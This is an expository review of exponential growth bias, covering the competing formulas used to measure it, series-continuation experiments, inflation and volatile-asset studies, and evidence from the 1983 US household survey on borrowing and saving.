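# Exponential growth bias and whether experts correct for it

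## What exponential growth bias is and how it is measured

Exponential growth bias is the systematic underestimation of a quantity that grows by a constant percentage per period. Such quantities include savings that earn compound interest, unpaid debts and case counts early in an epidemic. Psychologists have run experiments on the bias since 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rising series of numbers. Economists began studying it in the 2000s, hoping to explain why many households save little and borrow at high cost. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as the tendency "to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Linearising means treating growth by a constant percentage as growth by a constant amount. It is the best-known reason people underestimate exponential growth, but not the only one.

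### Growth by an amount and growth by a percentage

Suppose a saver puts 100 into an account that pays 10% a year and leaves it there for 30 years. If the bank paid interest only on the original 100, the balance would grow linearly, by 10 a year, and reach 400. With compounding, each year's interest stays in the account and earns interest too, so the account earns 10 in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.10 in the third. After 30 years it holds about 1,745. Of that, 100 is the deposit, 300 is interest on the deposit, and about 1,345 is interest on earlier interest. Someone who estimates the balance at 400 has left out the interest on earlier interest.

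In symbols, a starting amount P that grows at a rate i per period is worth, after t periods,

P × (1 + i)^t

The growth rate i is the percentage by which the quantity rises in one period, written as a decimal (0.10 for 10%). Researchers score people's estimates against the correct value, P × (1 + i)^t. Someone who linearises uses P × (1 + it) instead. The two results are close at first, but the gap widens over time. If P is 100 and i is 0.10, the correct value after two years is 121 and the linear estimate is 120. After ten years, they are 259 and 200.

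Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is another way to describe the same growth. Calculating it requires logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into repeated addition. Each year of 10% growth adds about 0.0953 to the natural logarithm of the balance, and a doubling adds 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0953, or about 7.3 years. For a small growth rate i, the natural logarithm of 1 + i is close to i, so dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. This is called the rule of 70, and here it gives 7 years. Four doublings take the saver from 100 to 1,600 in about 29 years, so a person who thinks in doublings can get near the correct value without a calculator.

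Logarithms also provide another way to draw the curve. On an ordinary graph, the balance rises slowly at first and then steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600, and the balance over all 30 years forms a straight line.

### Three formulas for the error

Wagenaar and Sagaria described their subjects' answers with two parameters. As Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restate the model, people continue a series as if they were multiplying by a constant factor at every step, only the wrong one. Applied to the savings account, the perceived value is

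P × [s × (1 + i)^β]^t

The exponent β, normally between 0 and 1, measures how much of the growth a person takes into account. It was about 0.20 for most subjects who saw series of numbers. The scale factor s measures a person's general tendency to give large numbers, whatever the growth rate. (The psychologists called it α, a letter economists later used for something else.)

Economists usually write this model differently. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, and Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, apply the scale factor once to the whole result, as P × s × (1 + i)^(βt), whereas Wagenaar's version applies it at every step. With β at 0.20 and a scale factor of just 1.02, Wagenaar's version puts the savings account at 321 after 30 years, and the economists' version puts it at 181. Using fitted values from the old experiments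 in the newer formula will therefore give the wrong answer.

Stango and Zinman's version for savings, as Schonger and Sele write it, drops the scale factor and keeps the shrunken exponent:

P × (1 + i)^(βt)

At β = 0.5, the saver perceives only 15 of the 30 years of growth and expects about 418. That is a multiple of 4.2, the square root of the true multiple of 17.4.

Borrowers usually meet the problem backwards. The lender names a sum and a monthly payment, and the borrower has to infer the interest rate. For this case Stango and Zinman (2007), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes*, start from the standard equation for a loan L repaid in t equal payments m:

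m = L × i + L × i / [(1 + i)^t − 1]

Someone who underestimates (1 + i)^t makes the last term too large, so they overestimate the payments required at any given rate and infer too low a rate from an actual payment. For example, $1,000 of furniture paid off in twelve instalments of $100 carries a true rate of about 35% a year. A borrower who treats growth as linear would expect to pay about $113 a month at that rate, and so takes $100 a month to mean 20%. This figure, called the add-on rate, is the $200 charge divided by the $1,000 loan. It doesn't account for the roughly half of the principal that the borrower has repaid by the middle of the year. Stango and Zinman show that this error is worst on short loans, the reverse of what happens with savings, because the principal on a very long loan hardly falls for years.

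Levy and Tasoff wanted a formula that would run all the way from full linearising to correct compounding. They imagine that the saver lets only a fraction α of the interest compound and puts the rest under the mattress, where it earns nothing more. For a constant interest rate, Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, an earlier draft of the same paper, reduce the formula to

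P × [(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it]

At α = 1 the second term is zero and the answer is correct. At α = 0 the first term is 1 and the answer is the linear 400. At α = 0.5 the account seems to compound at 5%, which turns 100 into 432, and to earn another 5 a year in simple interest, which adds 150, for a total of 582.

In Levy and Tasoff's equations, the compounding part grows at the reduced rate αi, so over a long horizon the result falls far below a weighted average of the correct value and the linear one. Schonger and Sele describe the formula as such an average, which at half weight would give about 1,072. Levy and Tasoff's own opening description, of an asset divided between two accounts, makes this misreading easy.

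The table shows the account over time. "Shrunken exponent" uses Stango and Zinman's savings formula with β = 0.5, and "partial compounding" uses Levy and Tasoff's formula with α = 0.5.

| Years | Correct value | Full linearising | Shrunken exponent | Partial compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 105 | 110 |
| 10 | 259 | 200 | 161 | 213 |
| 20 | 673 | 300 | 259 | 365 |
| 30 | 1,745 | 400 | 418 | 582 |

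The top row shows Levy and Tasoff's main objection to the older models. After one year no interest has yet earned interest, so a person who neglects compounding should still give the correct answer, 110. The shrunken exponent gives 100 × 1.1^0.5, or 104.88. Wagenaar and Sagaria's scale factor does not fix this. If it applies once, setting it at 1.0488 corrects the first year, but then the saver misjudges the 100 already in hand as 104.88. If it applies at every step, any value that corrects the first year also corrects all the others, and the bias disappears. Levy and Tasoff's formula gives (1 + αi) + (1 − α)i for the first year, which equals 1 + i whatever the value of α. This prediction fits their survey, in which three-quarters of people got the one-period question exactly right.

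That complaint is fair for problems that state the interest rate, but it is weaker against the experiments for which Wagenaar and Sagaria built their model. Their subjects had to work out the growth from a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. A person who misjudges the growth factor will get even the next number wrong.

The formulas also give different answers when a quantity shrinks. Something that loses 10% of its value each year keeps 59% after five years. Someone who fully linearises subtracts 10 points a year and gets 50%, which is too low, while a shrunken exponent of 0.5 gives 77%, which is too high. Levy and Tasoff report that their survey data support the low answer. Timmers and Wagenaar asked students to continue falling series of numbers and found that the students tended to expect too slow a fall. They pointed out that linear extrapolation cannot produce that error. Neither formula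 therefore describes people across every kind of task.

The models also differ in whether wording affects the answer. Under full linearising, the answer depends on the period used to state the growth. Ten per cent a year is equivalent to about 0.8% a month, but a saver who adds up 360 monthly amounts expects 387, while one who adds 100 for every doubling time expects about 513. With a shrunken exponent, the answer is 418 in every case because the formula depends only on the true multiple. If people do better when given a doubling time than when given a growth rate, that supports Levy and Tasoff's kind of model.

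### Turning answers into a measure

The simplest measure is the share of people whose estimate falls below the correct value. This doesn't show how far below the estimates fall, so researchers also report the typical estimate, which they need to calculate with a median or a logarithm. Suppose one person estimates the savings account at a quarter of its correct value and another at four times the correct value. Their estimates, 436 and 6,980, average 3,708, more than double the correct answer, so the pair would seem to overestimate growth even though their errors cancel on a logarithmic scale.

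A fitted parameter such as α or β summarises a person's answers in one number, but its meaning depends on the formula. For someone who always linearises, Levy and Tasoff's α is 0 at every horizon, while the shrunken exponent that fits their answers is 0.85 for a five-year problem and 0.48 for a thirty-year one. A researcher using the shrunken exponent could therefore conclude that the bias gets worse over longer horizons, even though the person reasons the same way in both problems. Levy and Tasoff's scale, with α between 0 and 1, cannot produce an estimate below 400 in the savings problem, whereas a β of 0.20 with no scale factor gives 177.

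The conditions under which people answer matter at least as much as the formula. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to apply formal mathematical rules. Schonger and Sele asked students not to use calculators and paid everyone a flat fee. Levy and Tasoff paid for accuracy and let people at home use whatever they liked, including spreadsheets and help from friends. Scores from the student experiments therefore measure intuition, while those from Levy and Tasoff's survey come closer to measuring what people would do with a real decision, when they may never check their intuition even with a calculator within reach.

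Stango and Zinman measured the bias with data from the 1983 US Survey of Consumer Finances. It asked people to guess the total cost of buying $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, and then the interest rate those payments implied. Each person's bias is the gap between the rate they stated and the rate implied by their guess at the total. Levy and Tasoff object that the survey offered no reward for accuracy, that the answer depends partly on what people believe about typical interest rates, and that answering correctly takes several arithmetical operations. Their own estimate of α uses ten questions, and they still found considerable measurement error in it. A single survey question is a weak basis for ranking individuals, though it can still reveal differences between large groups.

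### Why an estimate can be too low

A person who puts the savings account at 450 after 30 years may have gone wrong in quite different ways.

One possible cause is arithmetic error. A saver may know that an account multiplies by 1.1 each year but be unable to work out 1.1 to the thirtieth power, and so guess too low. Such errors produce a bias only if they lean in one direction, and there is reason to expect them to lean downward. Timmers and Wagenaar cite an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in which people estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 much more accurately than the same product written in ascending order. People expect a smaller result when the first numbers they see are small, and a growing series always begins with its smallest numbers.

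People may also have a wrong idea of the process. The linearising saver believes that the account gains the same amount each year, and applies that mistaken rule perfectly. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people's answers fit a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time such as t², better than they fit an exponential with the wrong parameters. For example, a saver who noticed that the balances 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10 and then by 11, and kept adding 1 to the increase each year, would reach 835 after 30 years. That is less than half the correct value, even though the saver saw that growth accelerates. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, describe a similar confusion in scatterplots, where noise can lead people to mistake an exponential curve for a quadratic one.

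Cordes, Foltice and Langer draw this distinction between arithmetic and conceptual problems in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* for a practical reason. A pocket calculator can fix the arithmetic but doesn't help someone who enters the wrong calculation. The fitted formulas can't show which problem a person has. Schonger and Sele call them "as-if" models, meaning that they predict people's answers but aren't meant to describe how people reach them. A saver with an α of 0.5 might half understand compounding, or might understand it fully but multiply badly.

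Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tried to separate finding the rule in a series from applying it, and attributed most of the error to finding the rule. When subjects extrapolated year by year, they used the same multiplier at each step, so they seemed to be applying a rule consistently but with too low a growth factor. Jones's polynomials are a competing account of the rule they used.

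Some arithmetic errors have nothing to do with compounding. In one of Levy and Tasoff's tasks, which involved regular deposits, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the deposits, which is a failure of addition. To exclude such errors, Levy and Tasoff define the bias by how people combine interest rates from different periods. Over two years with rates i and j, an account grows by a factor of 1 + i + j + ij. The final term is the interest on interest. In their formula, a biased saver reduces it to α² × ij and leaves the other terms unchanged. At α = 0.5, the saver ignores three-quarters of the interest on interest over the two years.

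A low estimate can also come from a belief about the future growth rate. A saver might compound flawlessly but expect the bank to pay 10% for ten years and 3% for the next twenty. The correct value under those assumptions is 468, which falls between the two half-biased answers of 418 and 582. If the bank keeps paying 10%, the forecast will be far too low, but not because of exponential growth bias. Outside the laboratory, expecting growth to slow is often sensible, because epidemics run out of people to infect and new products run out of customers. Researchers who want to exclude such expectations have to state in the question that growth will continue unchecked, as Wagenaar and Timmers did by asking for the future value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited".

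Exponential growth bias includes arithmetic errors and misunderstandings of how the process works, but not wrong beliefs about the growth rate. Those beliefs are factual errors that better compounding would not correct.

### Two tests of expertise

Domain experts and trained forecasters might both be expected to avoid the bias. A domain expert works in the field being forecast, such as an epidemiologist predicting case counts or an energy engineer predicting the price of solar panels. A trained forecaster has training or a proven record in forecasting, whatever the subject. One person can be both, but the skills are separate. An epidemiologist knows why an outbreak might slow down, while a trained forecaster may know little about viruses but know how to check a first guess against past events.

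Researchers can test either group with problems that have a known answer, such as the savings problem. Because the question gives the growth rate, everybody faces the same correct value, and an estimate of 400 can't be explained by a different view of the future. Such problems therefore test the bias itself more cleanly, but they are less like the work experts do. An epidemiologist who guesses badly in 30 seconds may never guess at work, where a computer model does the compounding.

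The other test compares forecasts with what later happened. It measures the accuracy that matters to people who rely on experts, and the experts can use their usual tools and knowledge, but the cause of an error is much harder to identify. A forecast may be too low because the forecaster neglected compounding, used the wrong growth rate or was unlucky, and an accurate forecast may contain two errors that cancelled out. If many forecasts are all too low, bad luck is a less likely explanation, but the forecasters may share a mistaken belief about the growth rate.

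Asking forecasters for the growth rate they expect, as well as the final figure, can supply the missing evidence. A forecaster who predicts steady growth of 10% a year and a thirty-year total of 600 has made an inconsistent forecast, and this is clear before the outcome is known. If the total agrees with the stated growth rate and both turn out too low, the forecaster's error was in the growth rate they expected.

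## Laboratory experiments on continuing a series of numbers

In a 1975 study, Wagenaar and Sagaria told students that a pollution index was 3 in 1970 and 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. They asked the students to estimate the index for 1979 by intuition. Each number is about 2.72 times the one before, so the index would reach roughly 22,000 by 1979 if that growth continued. Nine in ten students gave an estimate below half of that.

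The fitted parameters show roughly how far the forecasts fell short. The typical β of 0.20 reduces the yearly multiplier from 2.72 to 1.22, so a student who made no other error would expect an index of about 400 in 1979. (For graphs, Timmers and Wagenaar put β at only 0.04.) Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, report scale factors of 1.0 or slightly more. Even a factor of 1.1, applied at each of the five steps, raises the forecast only to about 650.

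Good and bad forecasters had similar values of β but differed in the scale factor, which reflects their readiness to give large numbers. Experience also mainly affected the scale factor. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that the task was too hard for everybody, which would hide differences in ability.

### Falling series, extra points and a pond

Timmers and Wagenaar's easier task, published in 1977, used a falling quantity instead of a rising one. Many rising quantities have an inverse that falls. For example, land per person shrinks as a population grows, and a dollar buys less petrol as prices rise. If people judge the falling quantity more accurately, officials could use it to describe growth.

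Thirty-five students in Utrecht saw 21 falling series of numbers for the years 1971 to 1975. The series started near 1,000, 25,000 or 625,000 and fell by 10% to 67% a year. One group predicted the value for 1980, and the other was given a value and predicted the year in which the series would reach it.

About a quarter of the first group matched the correct values. For the middle student, β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on where the series started, but for the student three-quarters of the way down the ranking it was only 0.22 to 0.31. A series that starts at 25,000 and falls by 59% a year should reach 7.6 in 1980. The fitted parameters imply an answer of about 24 from the middle student, which is three times too high, and 142 from the weaker one. These errors are large, but a β of 0.20 in a rising series with the reciprocal multiplier produces a larger one, a forecast 37 times too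 low.

The second group did better still. The correct year was always 1980, and even the student three-quarters of the way down named 1980 or 1982. But a small error in the year can mean a large error in the quantity. In the series above, the value falls by a factor of six in two years.

Jones predicted in 1977 that people would continue a series more accurately if they saw more of its numbers. He thought people use the simplest polynomial that fits the series, and a polynomial that passes through more points contains higher powers and climbs faster. Wagenaar and Timmers expected more numbers to make people less accurate. They thought people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, and extra points make those differences smaller.

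They tested this on 128 psychology students in Leiden, who had 20 seconds for each problem. Every student saw rising series with the same first and last numbers, but some saw three points, some five and some seven. For the series from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100. The table compares two polynomial forecasts with the answers implied by the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted. One polynomial passes through every point, and the other is the quadratic that comes closest to them.

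| Points shown | Students' answers | Polynomial through every point | Closest quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 737 | 737 |
| 5 | 440 | 2,625 | 735 |
| 7 | 320 | 4,035 | 722 |

Extra points lowered the students' answers, so the first polynomial account fails. The quadratic, which Jones later defended, does better because it gives answers of roughly the right size throughout, but it predicts almost no change where the students' answers more than halved.

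Seeing fewer points did not make students more sensitive to growth, either. The fitted β stayed near zero in all three conditions (−0.09, 0.07 and 0.03). The scale factor did change. Over the whole forecast, it was 7.6 with three points and 1.9 with seven. Students who saw the series jump from 20 to 148 seem to have realized that the answer would be large without noticing how its size depended on the growth rate.

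Wagenaar and Timmers found that extra observations had the same effect when people saw no numbers. Their pond-and-duckweed experiments, published in 1979, replaced the index with weed spreading over a pond. The task recalls an old riddle about pond weed that doubles every day. The weed covers half the pond the day before it covers all of it, and only 3% five days before. People in the experiments also underestimated the spread, so the error does not depend on reading figures in a table.

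### Prices with a stated rate of inflation

None of these instructions stated the rule that generated the series. Even a process that goes on "uninhibited", as Wagenaar and Timmers put it, need not grow by a constant percentage. Jones objected that no continuation of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 is correct until somebody states the rule. This objection is logically sound, because infinitely many curves pass through five points and a student who continues along one of them has not made an arithmetic mistake.

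In experiments published in 1983, Keren met this objection by stating the growth rate. In one condition, his Canadian subjects read that an item had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation had been 70% a year and would stay at that rate. They then predicted the price 13 years later. Their median answer was $20.70, while the correct value is $2,971.

That answer is too low even for someone who assumes linear growth at the stated rate, since adding 70% of $3.00 every year gives $30.30 after 13 years. Adding the last price rise, $1.24, every year is a cruder rule but fits better, giving $19.12. One median can't establish that people used this rule, but it suggests that many of them ignored the 70% and continued the list of prices.

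Canada had seen little inflation, so Keren ran two further experiments in Israel, where prices had been rising fast, to see whether people who had lived with high inflation would do better. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, reports that the Israelis' β was more realistic, though still too low. Everyday experience is a plausible reason, but Keren could not assign people to countries at random, and Israelis who remembered how far prices had climbed might have given bigger numbers without understanding compounding any better.

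Jones and Keren agreed about the effect of experience but disagreed about how people calculated their answers. Keren had fitted the two-parameter model, with the scale factor applied once. In the 70% example, this model treats people as if they had started from $5.73 instead of $3.00 and let the price grow for 2.43 years instead of 13. Jones found this absurd, since the subjects had been shown the true price and number of years. He proposed that they continued the prices along a quadratic curve, which gives $55.40. He also showed that the Canadians' answers fell below the quadratic forecasts and the Israelis' above them, as he would expect if experience of inflation teaches people that prices can grow faster than a polynomial.

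Keren replied that Jones had chosen this prediction after seeing the results, and that a small shift in the reference line would produce the same crossover for the exponential model. The quadratic also has three coefficients, while the exponential model has two, which weakened Jones's claim that his model was simpler. Keren thought that people knew the growth was faster than linear and tried to make up for their small exponent by multiplying the result, though not by enough. He conceded that neither his data nor Wagenaar's could decide between the models. That seems right, and Jones's complaint about the $5.73 is a weak objection to the exponential model, since that model is only an "as-if" description.

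### Hamann's critique of the 1975 study

Scientists kept citing the pollution experiment for decades, and cited it more during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many of them blamed the spread of the virus partly on people's failure to understand exponential growth. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study "seriously flawed" because, in his view, the researchers themselves underestimated exponential growth when they designed it. He treats the study's fame as a warning against citing classic papers without reading them critically.

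Hamann chose his title because the 1975 experiment doesn't properly support its conclusion, but the mistake behind it is itself an example of the bias and so supports the conclusion anyway. This is thin evidence. It concerns one team, which Hamann picked out because it had erred, and we can't tell from it how common or how large the bias is. The 1975 conclusion therefore needs support from sounder experiments.

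The published series has a small flaw. Its numbers are rounded powers of e, so the ratios between them are not constant: 20 is 2.86 times 7, 55 is 2.75 times 20, and 148 is 2.69 times 55. A careful student could conclude that growth was slowing. But even if the student let the ratio keep falling to 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2, the forecast for 1979 would be about 11,700, which is still more than half the supposedly correct value. Rounding therefore can't explain why nine in ten answered below half.

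Jones's objection about the unstated rule is more serious, and it applies equally to the experiments after 1975 that used falling series and extra data points. The comparison between conditions in those experiments is still valid. Three points and seven points described the same curve, so the Leiden students should not have answered so differently, whatever rule they had in mind.

Other experiments state the growth rate, so a low answer can't be explained by the subject and the researchers having different curves in mind. Keren's early experiment and Levy and Tasoff's survey both did this. Schonger and Sele described a disease with 974 cases, told one group that cases grew by 9% a day and another that they doubled every eight days, and asked both for the number after 30 days. The case for the bias depends on these studies, and the 1975 pollution index is more useful as an illustration than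 as a measurement.

### Linearising, anchoring or compressed numbers

Psychologists have offered several explanations for the low answers. Rising series alone do little to distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict that people will guess too low. Falling series are more useful. Timmers and Wagenaar, for example, printed the series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. Five steps later this series should reach 3, while the pollution index, which rises, should reach 22,026.

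Someone who linearises adds the last yearly increase, 93, five times to 148 and gets 613, which is about what students answered. In the falling series the last drop was 694, so the same rule takes the index below zero within a year. Even someone who stopped at zero would answer too low. The students in Utrecht mostly answered too high, so linearising explains only the rising series.

Timmers and Wagenaar thought that any polynomial would err in the same direction as the straight line. But the quadratic that best fits the five falling numbers has already turned upwards, and it gives about 6,700 for the following year.

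Anchoring means starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. If people anchor on the last value, they start at 148 in the rising series and don't go high enough, or start at 403 in the falling series and don't go low enough. Both errors match what students did. Anchoring also explains why falling series are easier, since the correct answer is 400 below the anchor in the falling series and almost 22,000 above it in the rising one. But it doesn't explain why the number of data points matters. Students who saw three, five or seven points all had the same last value, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than two. Anchoring also doesn't predict how far people will adjust, which makes it hard to refute with a single series.

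A third idea is that people perceive large numbers as closer together than they are, so that the step from 1,000 to 2,000 feels smaller than 1,000 single steps would. Whether this would cause underestimation depends on how strongly people compress large numbers. If they perceived numbers on a fully logarithmic scale, both series would look like straight lines and people would continue both correctly. If the compression were milder, such as a square root, someone who continued the square roots in a straight line would reach about 1,290 in the rising series, which is too low, and zero in the second year of the falling one, which is too soon.

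People may instead compress their answers, hesitating to write down a number far bigger than any they have just read. That would lower forecasts for rising series but not for falling ones, where the answers are small. This explanation fits the finding that forecasters of rising series differed mainly in the scale factor, but it doesn't explain why most students still underestimated how fast falling series would fall. The size of the numbers does not seem to be the obstacle in any case, because series that started at 625,000 produced the same fitted parameters as series that started at 1,000.

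Timmers and Wagenaar's own explanation accounts for more of the pattern. They proposed that people estimate the growth rate from the first few differences and take more of it into account when those differences are large. The first differences are the largest in a falling series and the smallest in a rising one, and adding points makes all the differences smaller. But this explanation only covers people who have to work out the growth rate. Keren's subjects were given the rate and their estimates were still too low by a factor of more than 100, so people must make at least one other error when they apply a rate they already know.

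### Growth with random ups and downs

Growth is steady in all of these experiments, whereas an investment gains in some years and loses in others. Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden skewness*, described a volatile asset to 69 students in Berlin. Its price started at 10,000 and was equally likely to rise 70% or fall 60% in each of twelve periods. The students bet on one of five ranges for the final price and won €20 if a simulated price landed in that range.

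A gain of 70% followed by a loss of 60% leaves the owner with a 32% loss, since 1.7 × 0.4 is 0.68, although adding the percentages suggests a 10% gain. If the gain and the loss are equally likely in each period, 100 becomes 289, 68, 68 or 16 after two periods, with equal chances. The mean is 110.25 and the median, the middle outcome, is 68. Over twelve periods, starting from 10,000, a few very lucky runs raise the mean to about 18,000, while the median falls to 989. Statisticians call such a lopsided distribution skewed.

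The price ends below 6,400 about 80% of the time, but only four students bet on that range. Thirty bet on the range from 12,800 to 19,200, which contains the mean and has about a 12% chance of winning. Another 31 chose the ranges on either side of it, where the price cannot land because it finishes at 4,202 after seven gains, 17,858 after eight and 75,896 after nine. The average student could expect to win about €2, compared with €16 for the best bet.

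These choices look like a confusion of the mean with the median, but linearising would also produce them. The average change is a gain of 5% per period, and someone who adds 5% of the starting price twelve times gets 16,000, in the same range as the mean. Someone who adds up gains and losses this way would take the distribution to be symmetrical, with the same mean and median.

Ensthaler and colleagues asked 127 students for the most likely price of an asset after twelve periods. There were four assets, all starting at 100, and each student was asked about two of them. For these assets, the most likely price is also the median. Students earned €20 if at least one of 100 simulated prices came within 1 of their answer.

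| Possible changes per period | Correct median | Estimate from linearising | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.9 | 160 | 87% too high |
| +40% or −30% | 88.6 | 160 | 70% too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 179 | 160 | 57% too low |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | 89% too low |

Linearising predicts the direction of the errors in every row, including the small and statistically insignificant tendency in the third. The last row is the most informative. The mean of that asset is about 8,600, so a student who compounded correctly but confused the mean with the median would have answered too high, yet nearly nine in ten answered too low. The confusion therefore seems to come from neglecting compounding, which also makes people too pessimistic about strong growth and too optimistic about large swings.

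The exact size of the answers fits linearising less well. In another experiment, 68 students chose repeatedly between the first asset, now starting at 10,000, and a bet with even odds. Their choices revealed the median they expected. Linearising predicts a median of 16,000, but the most common answer in the first round, from 41% of students, was between 9,000 and 12,000, around the starting price. These students may have anchored on that price or assumed that gains and losses cancel out. The format may also have influenced them, since 9,000 and 12,000 were the middle two of the ten thresholds listed, and people unsure of an answer often pick the middle. After five rounds with feedback, 86% of students still put the median too high.

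A separate group of 60 students received an extra page that worked through two periods of the asset and listed the chance of winning at every threshold. About 70% of them chose correctly in the first round, compared with none of the students without the page. This makes it unlikely that the students without the page chose wrongly just because they enjoyed risk or misunderstood the bet. It doesn't prove that the students with the page had learned to compound, because they could have read the right choice off the list of chances.

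The error gets worse over more periods. Ensthaler and colleagues gave 58 students in London calculators and asked them about an asset that started at 100 and rose or fell by about 20% each period. After 14 periods the asset's median value is 89, and between 55% and 69% of students overestimated it, depending on the round. After 140 periods the median is 30, and at least 79% overestimated it in every round. Nearly all of these students also expected too narrow a range of outcomes.

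A last experiment used 2,000-day stretches of the German stock index. Some students judged a fund that follows the index, and others judged a "leveraged" fund that triples each day's percentage change. Both groups overestimated the median outcome, but those judging the leveraged fund misjudged the spread and lopsidedness of its outcomes much more. Private investors in real leveraged funds have been perplexed to lose money over a period when the index rose. This can happen in just two days. If the index falls by 10% and then rises by 12%, it gains 0.8% overall, while the leveraged fund loses 4.8%.

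## Surveys and experiments on saving and borrowing

Few households own leveraged funds, but almost all save or borrow, and interest compounds on both savings and debts. Economists expect exponential growth bias to make people save too little and borrow too much. This prediction isn't obvious, because the same mistake can also lead people to save more.

### How the bias could lower saving

Someone who treats compound growth as linear expects 100 saved at 10% a year to grow to 400 after 30 years, instead of 1,745. Saving then looks like a poor alternative to spending the money today. But the same error would make someone determined to reach a fixed target save too much. To reach 1,745, they would think they had to deposit 436, when 100 is enough.

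Which effect is stronger depends on how readily people shift spending between the present and the future when the return on saving changes, which economists call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Levy and Tasoff prove that a biased person overspends early in life whenever this elasticity is above 1. When it is below 1, the result depends on when the person's income arrives.

The timing of income matters because the bias also distorts the value of future pay. At 9% interest, $100 grows to $237 in ten years, so a promise of $237 in ten years is worth $100 today. A person who fully linearises thinks $100 would grow to only $190, and so values the same promise at about $125. Most people earn over decades, so the bias makes them overestimate their lifetime wealth when young. Levy and Tasoff calculate that someone who earns the US median wage from age 20 to 65 and dies at 78 would overspend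 at 20, as long as they don't plan to spend less as they age. The calculation assumes a 5% return after inflation and unlimited access to credit. In practice, 20-year-olds often can't borrow against their future pay, which limits how much they can overspend.

The model also predicts that biased savers will plan to spend more over time, because their balances keep turning out larger than expected, and that biased borrowers will have to cut back, because their debts keep growing more than expected. Committing to a plan in advance, a common remedy for impatience, can make matters worse because it locks in the mistaken plan.

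### A car loan judged by its payments

Suppose a buyer borrows $6,000 for a car and repays $167 a month for four years. The payments total $8,016, so the interest is $2,016, or $504 a year. Dividing $504 by $6,000 gives an add-on rate of 8.4%. A borrower who fully linearises would infer the same rate from Stango and Zinman's loan equation. The true rate is 15%, because the buyer owes only about $3,360 on average.

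The error matters if the buyer also has $6,000 in an account that pays 10%, because borrowing at 8.4% to keep that money invested looks profitable. After four years the savings would have grown to about $8,785, but a buyer who paid cash and put $167 a month into the same account would have about $9,720.

Levy and Tasoff's model gives a different account of the same loan. Their borrower projects both the debt and the payments forward to the final month. The debt compounds for four years and the average payment for only about two, so a borrower who neglects compounding underestimates the final value of the debt more than that of the payments. At a quoted rate of 15%, a borrower who ignores compounding entirely would expect to pay about $155 a month. Given the true payment of $167, however, the same borrower would infer a rate of about 24% instead of 15%.

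Both models therefore predict too much borrowing, Stango and Zinman's when lenders quote a payment and Levy and Tasoff's when they quote an interest rate. American car dealers advertised low monthly payments, and Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised its loans at "1 percent per day". At that rate, a debt would grow to 38 times its original size in a year with daily compounding, but to less than five times without compounding.

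### The 1983 survey of American households

The largest body of evidence on borrowing comes from the 1983 furniture question, which asked people to guess the total cost of a $1,000 instalment purchase and then the interest rate this implied. Stango and Zinman found that households with larger errors borrowed more, saved less and preferred loans with shorter terms. They also used financial advice more and benefited more from it. Levy and Tasoff, summarising the same research, add that these households had lower net worth and kept less of their portfolios in stocks. Their short-term debts were larger relative to income, but their long-term debts were not. This fits the theory well, because the error in judging a rate from the payments nearly disappears on long loans. General carelessness with money would not obviously affect short-term debt alone.

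*Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an early draft of this research by Stango and Zinman, groups the households by the difference between the interest rate they stated and the rate implied by their guess at the total.

| Gap in percentage points | Average guess at total cost | Average stated rate | Carry a credit card balance | Borrowed for a recent large purchase | Saved recently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
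| −5 to 10 | $1,107 | 13% | 42% | 29% | 51% |
| 10 to 20 | $1,188 | 18% | 48% | 40% | 41% |
| 20 to 50 | $1,295 | 17% | 57% | 46% | 34% |
| Over 50 | $1,680 | 16% | 54% | 49% | 28% |

Part of this pattern comes from other differences between the groups. The most accurate households earned about $38,000 a year on average, compared with about $23,000 for the least accurate, and were almost twice as likely to have a college degree. After adjusting for income, assets, education, occupation and other characteristics, Stango and Zinman found that households with a gap above 10 points were still about 7 percentage points more likely to carry a card balance and about 7 points more likely to have borrowed for a recent purchase. The results for saving were less consistent and depended on how the researchers grouped the errors.

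The table also shows a weakness in the measure. The stated rate hardly differs between the three less accurate groups and is close to the credit card rates of the time. Almost all the variation comes from the guess at the total cost. A household could therefore score as highly biased because it thinks furniture shops charge a lot for credit and then names a familiar interest rate.

Linearising doesn't fully explain the answers either. It would lead people to give the add-on rate, which about a quarter of respondents did, but most gave a lower rate. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, object that forgetting the principal shrinks is a different mistake from failing to appreciate exponential growth. Someone who understands compounding perfectly could still make the first mistake and answer 8.4% for the car loan above.

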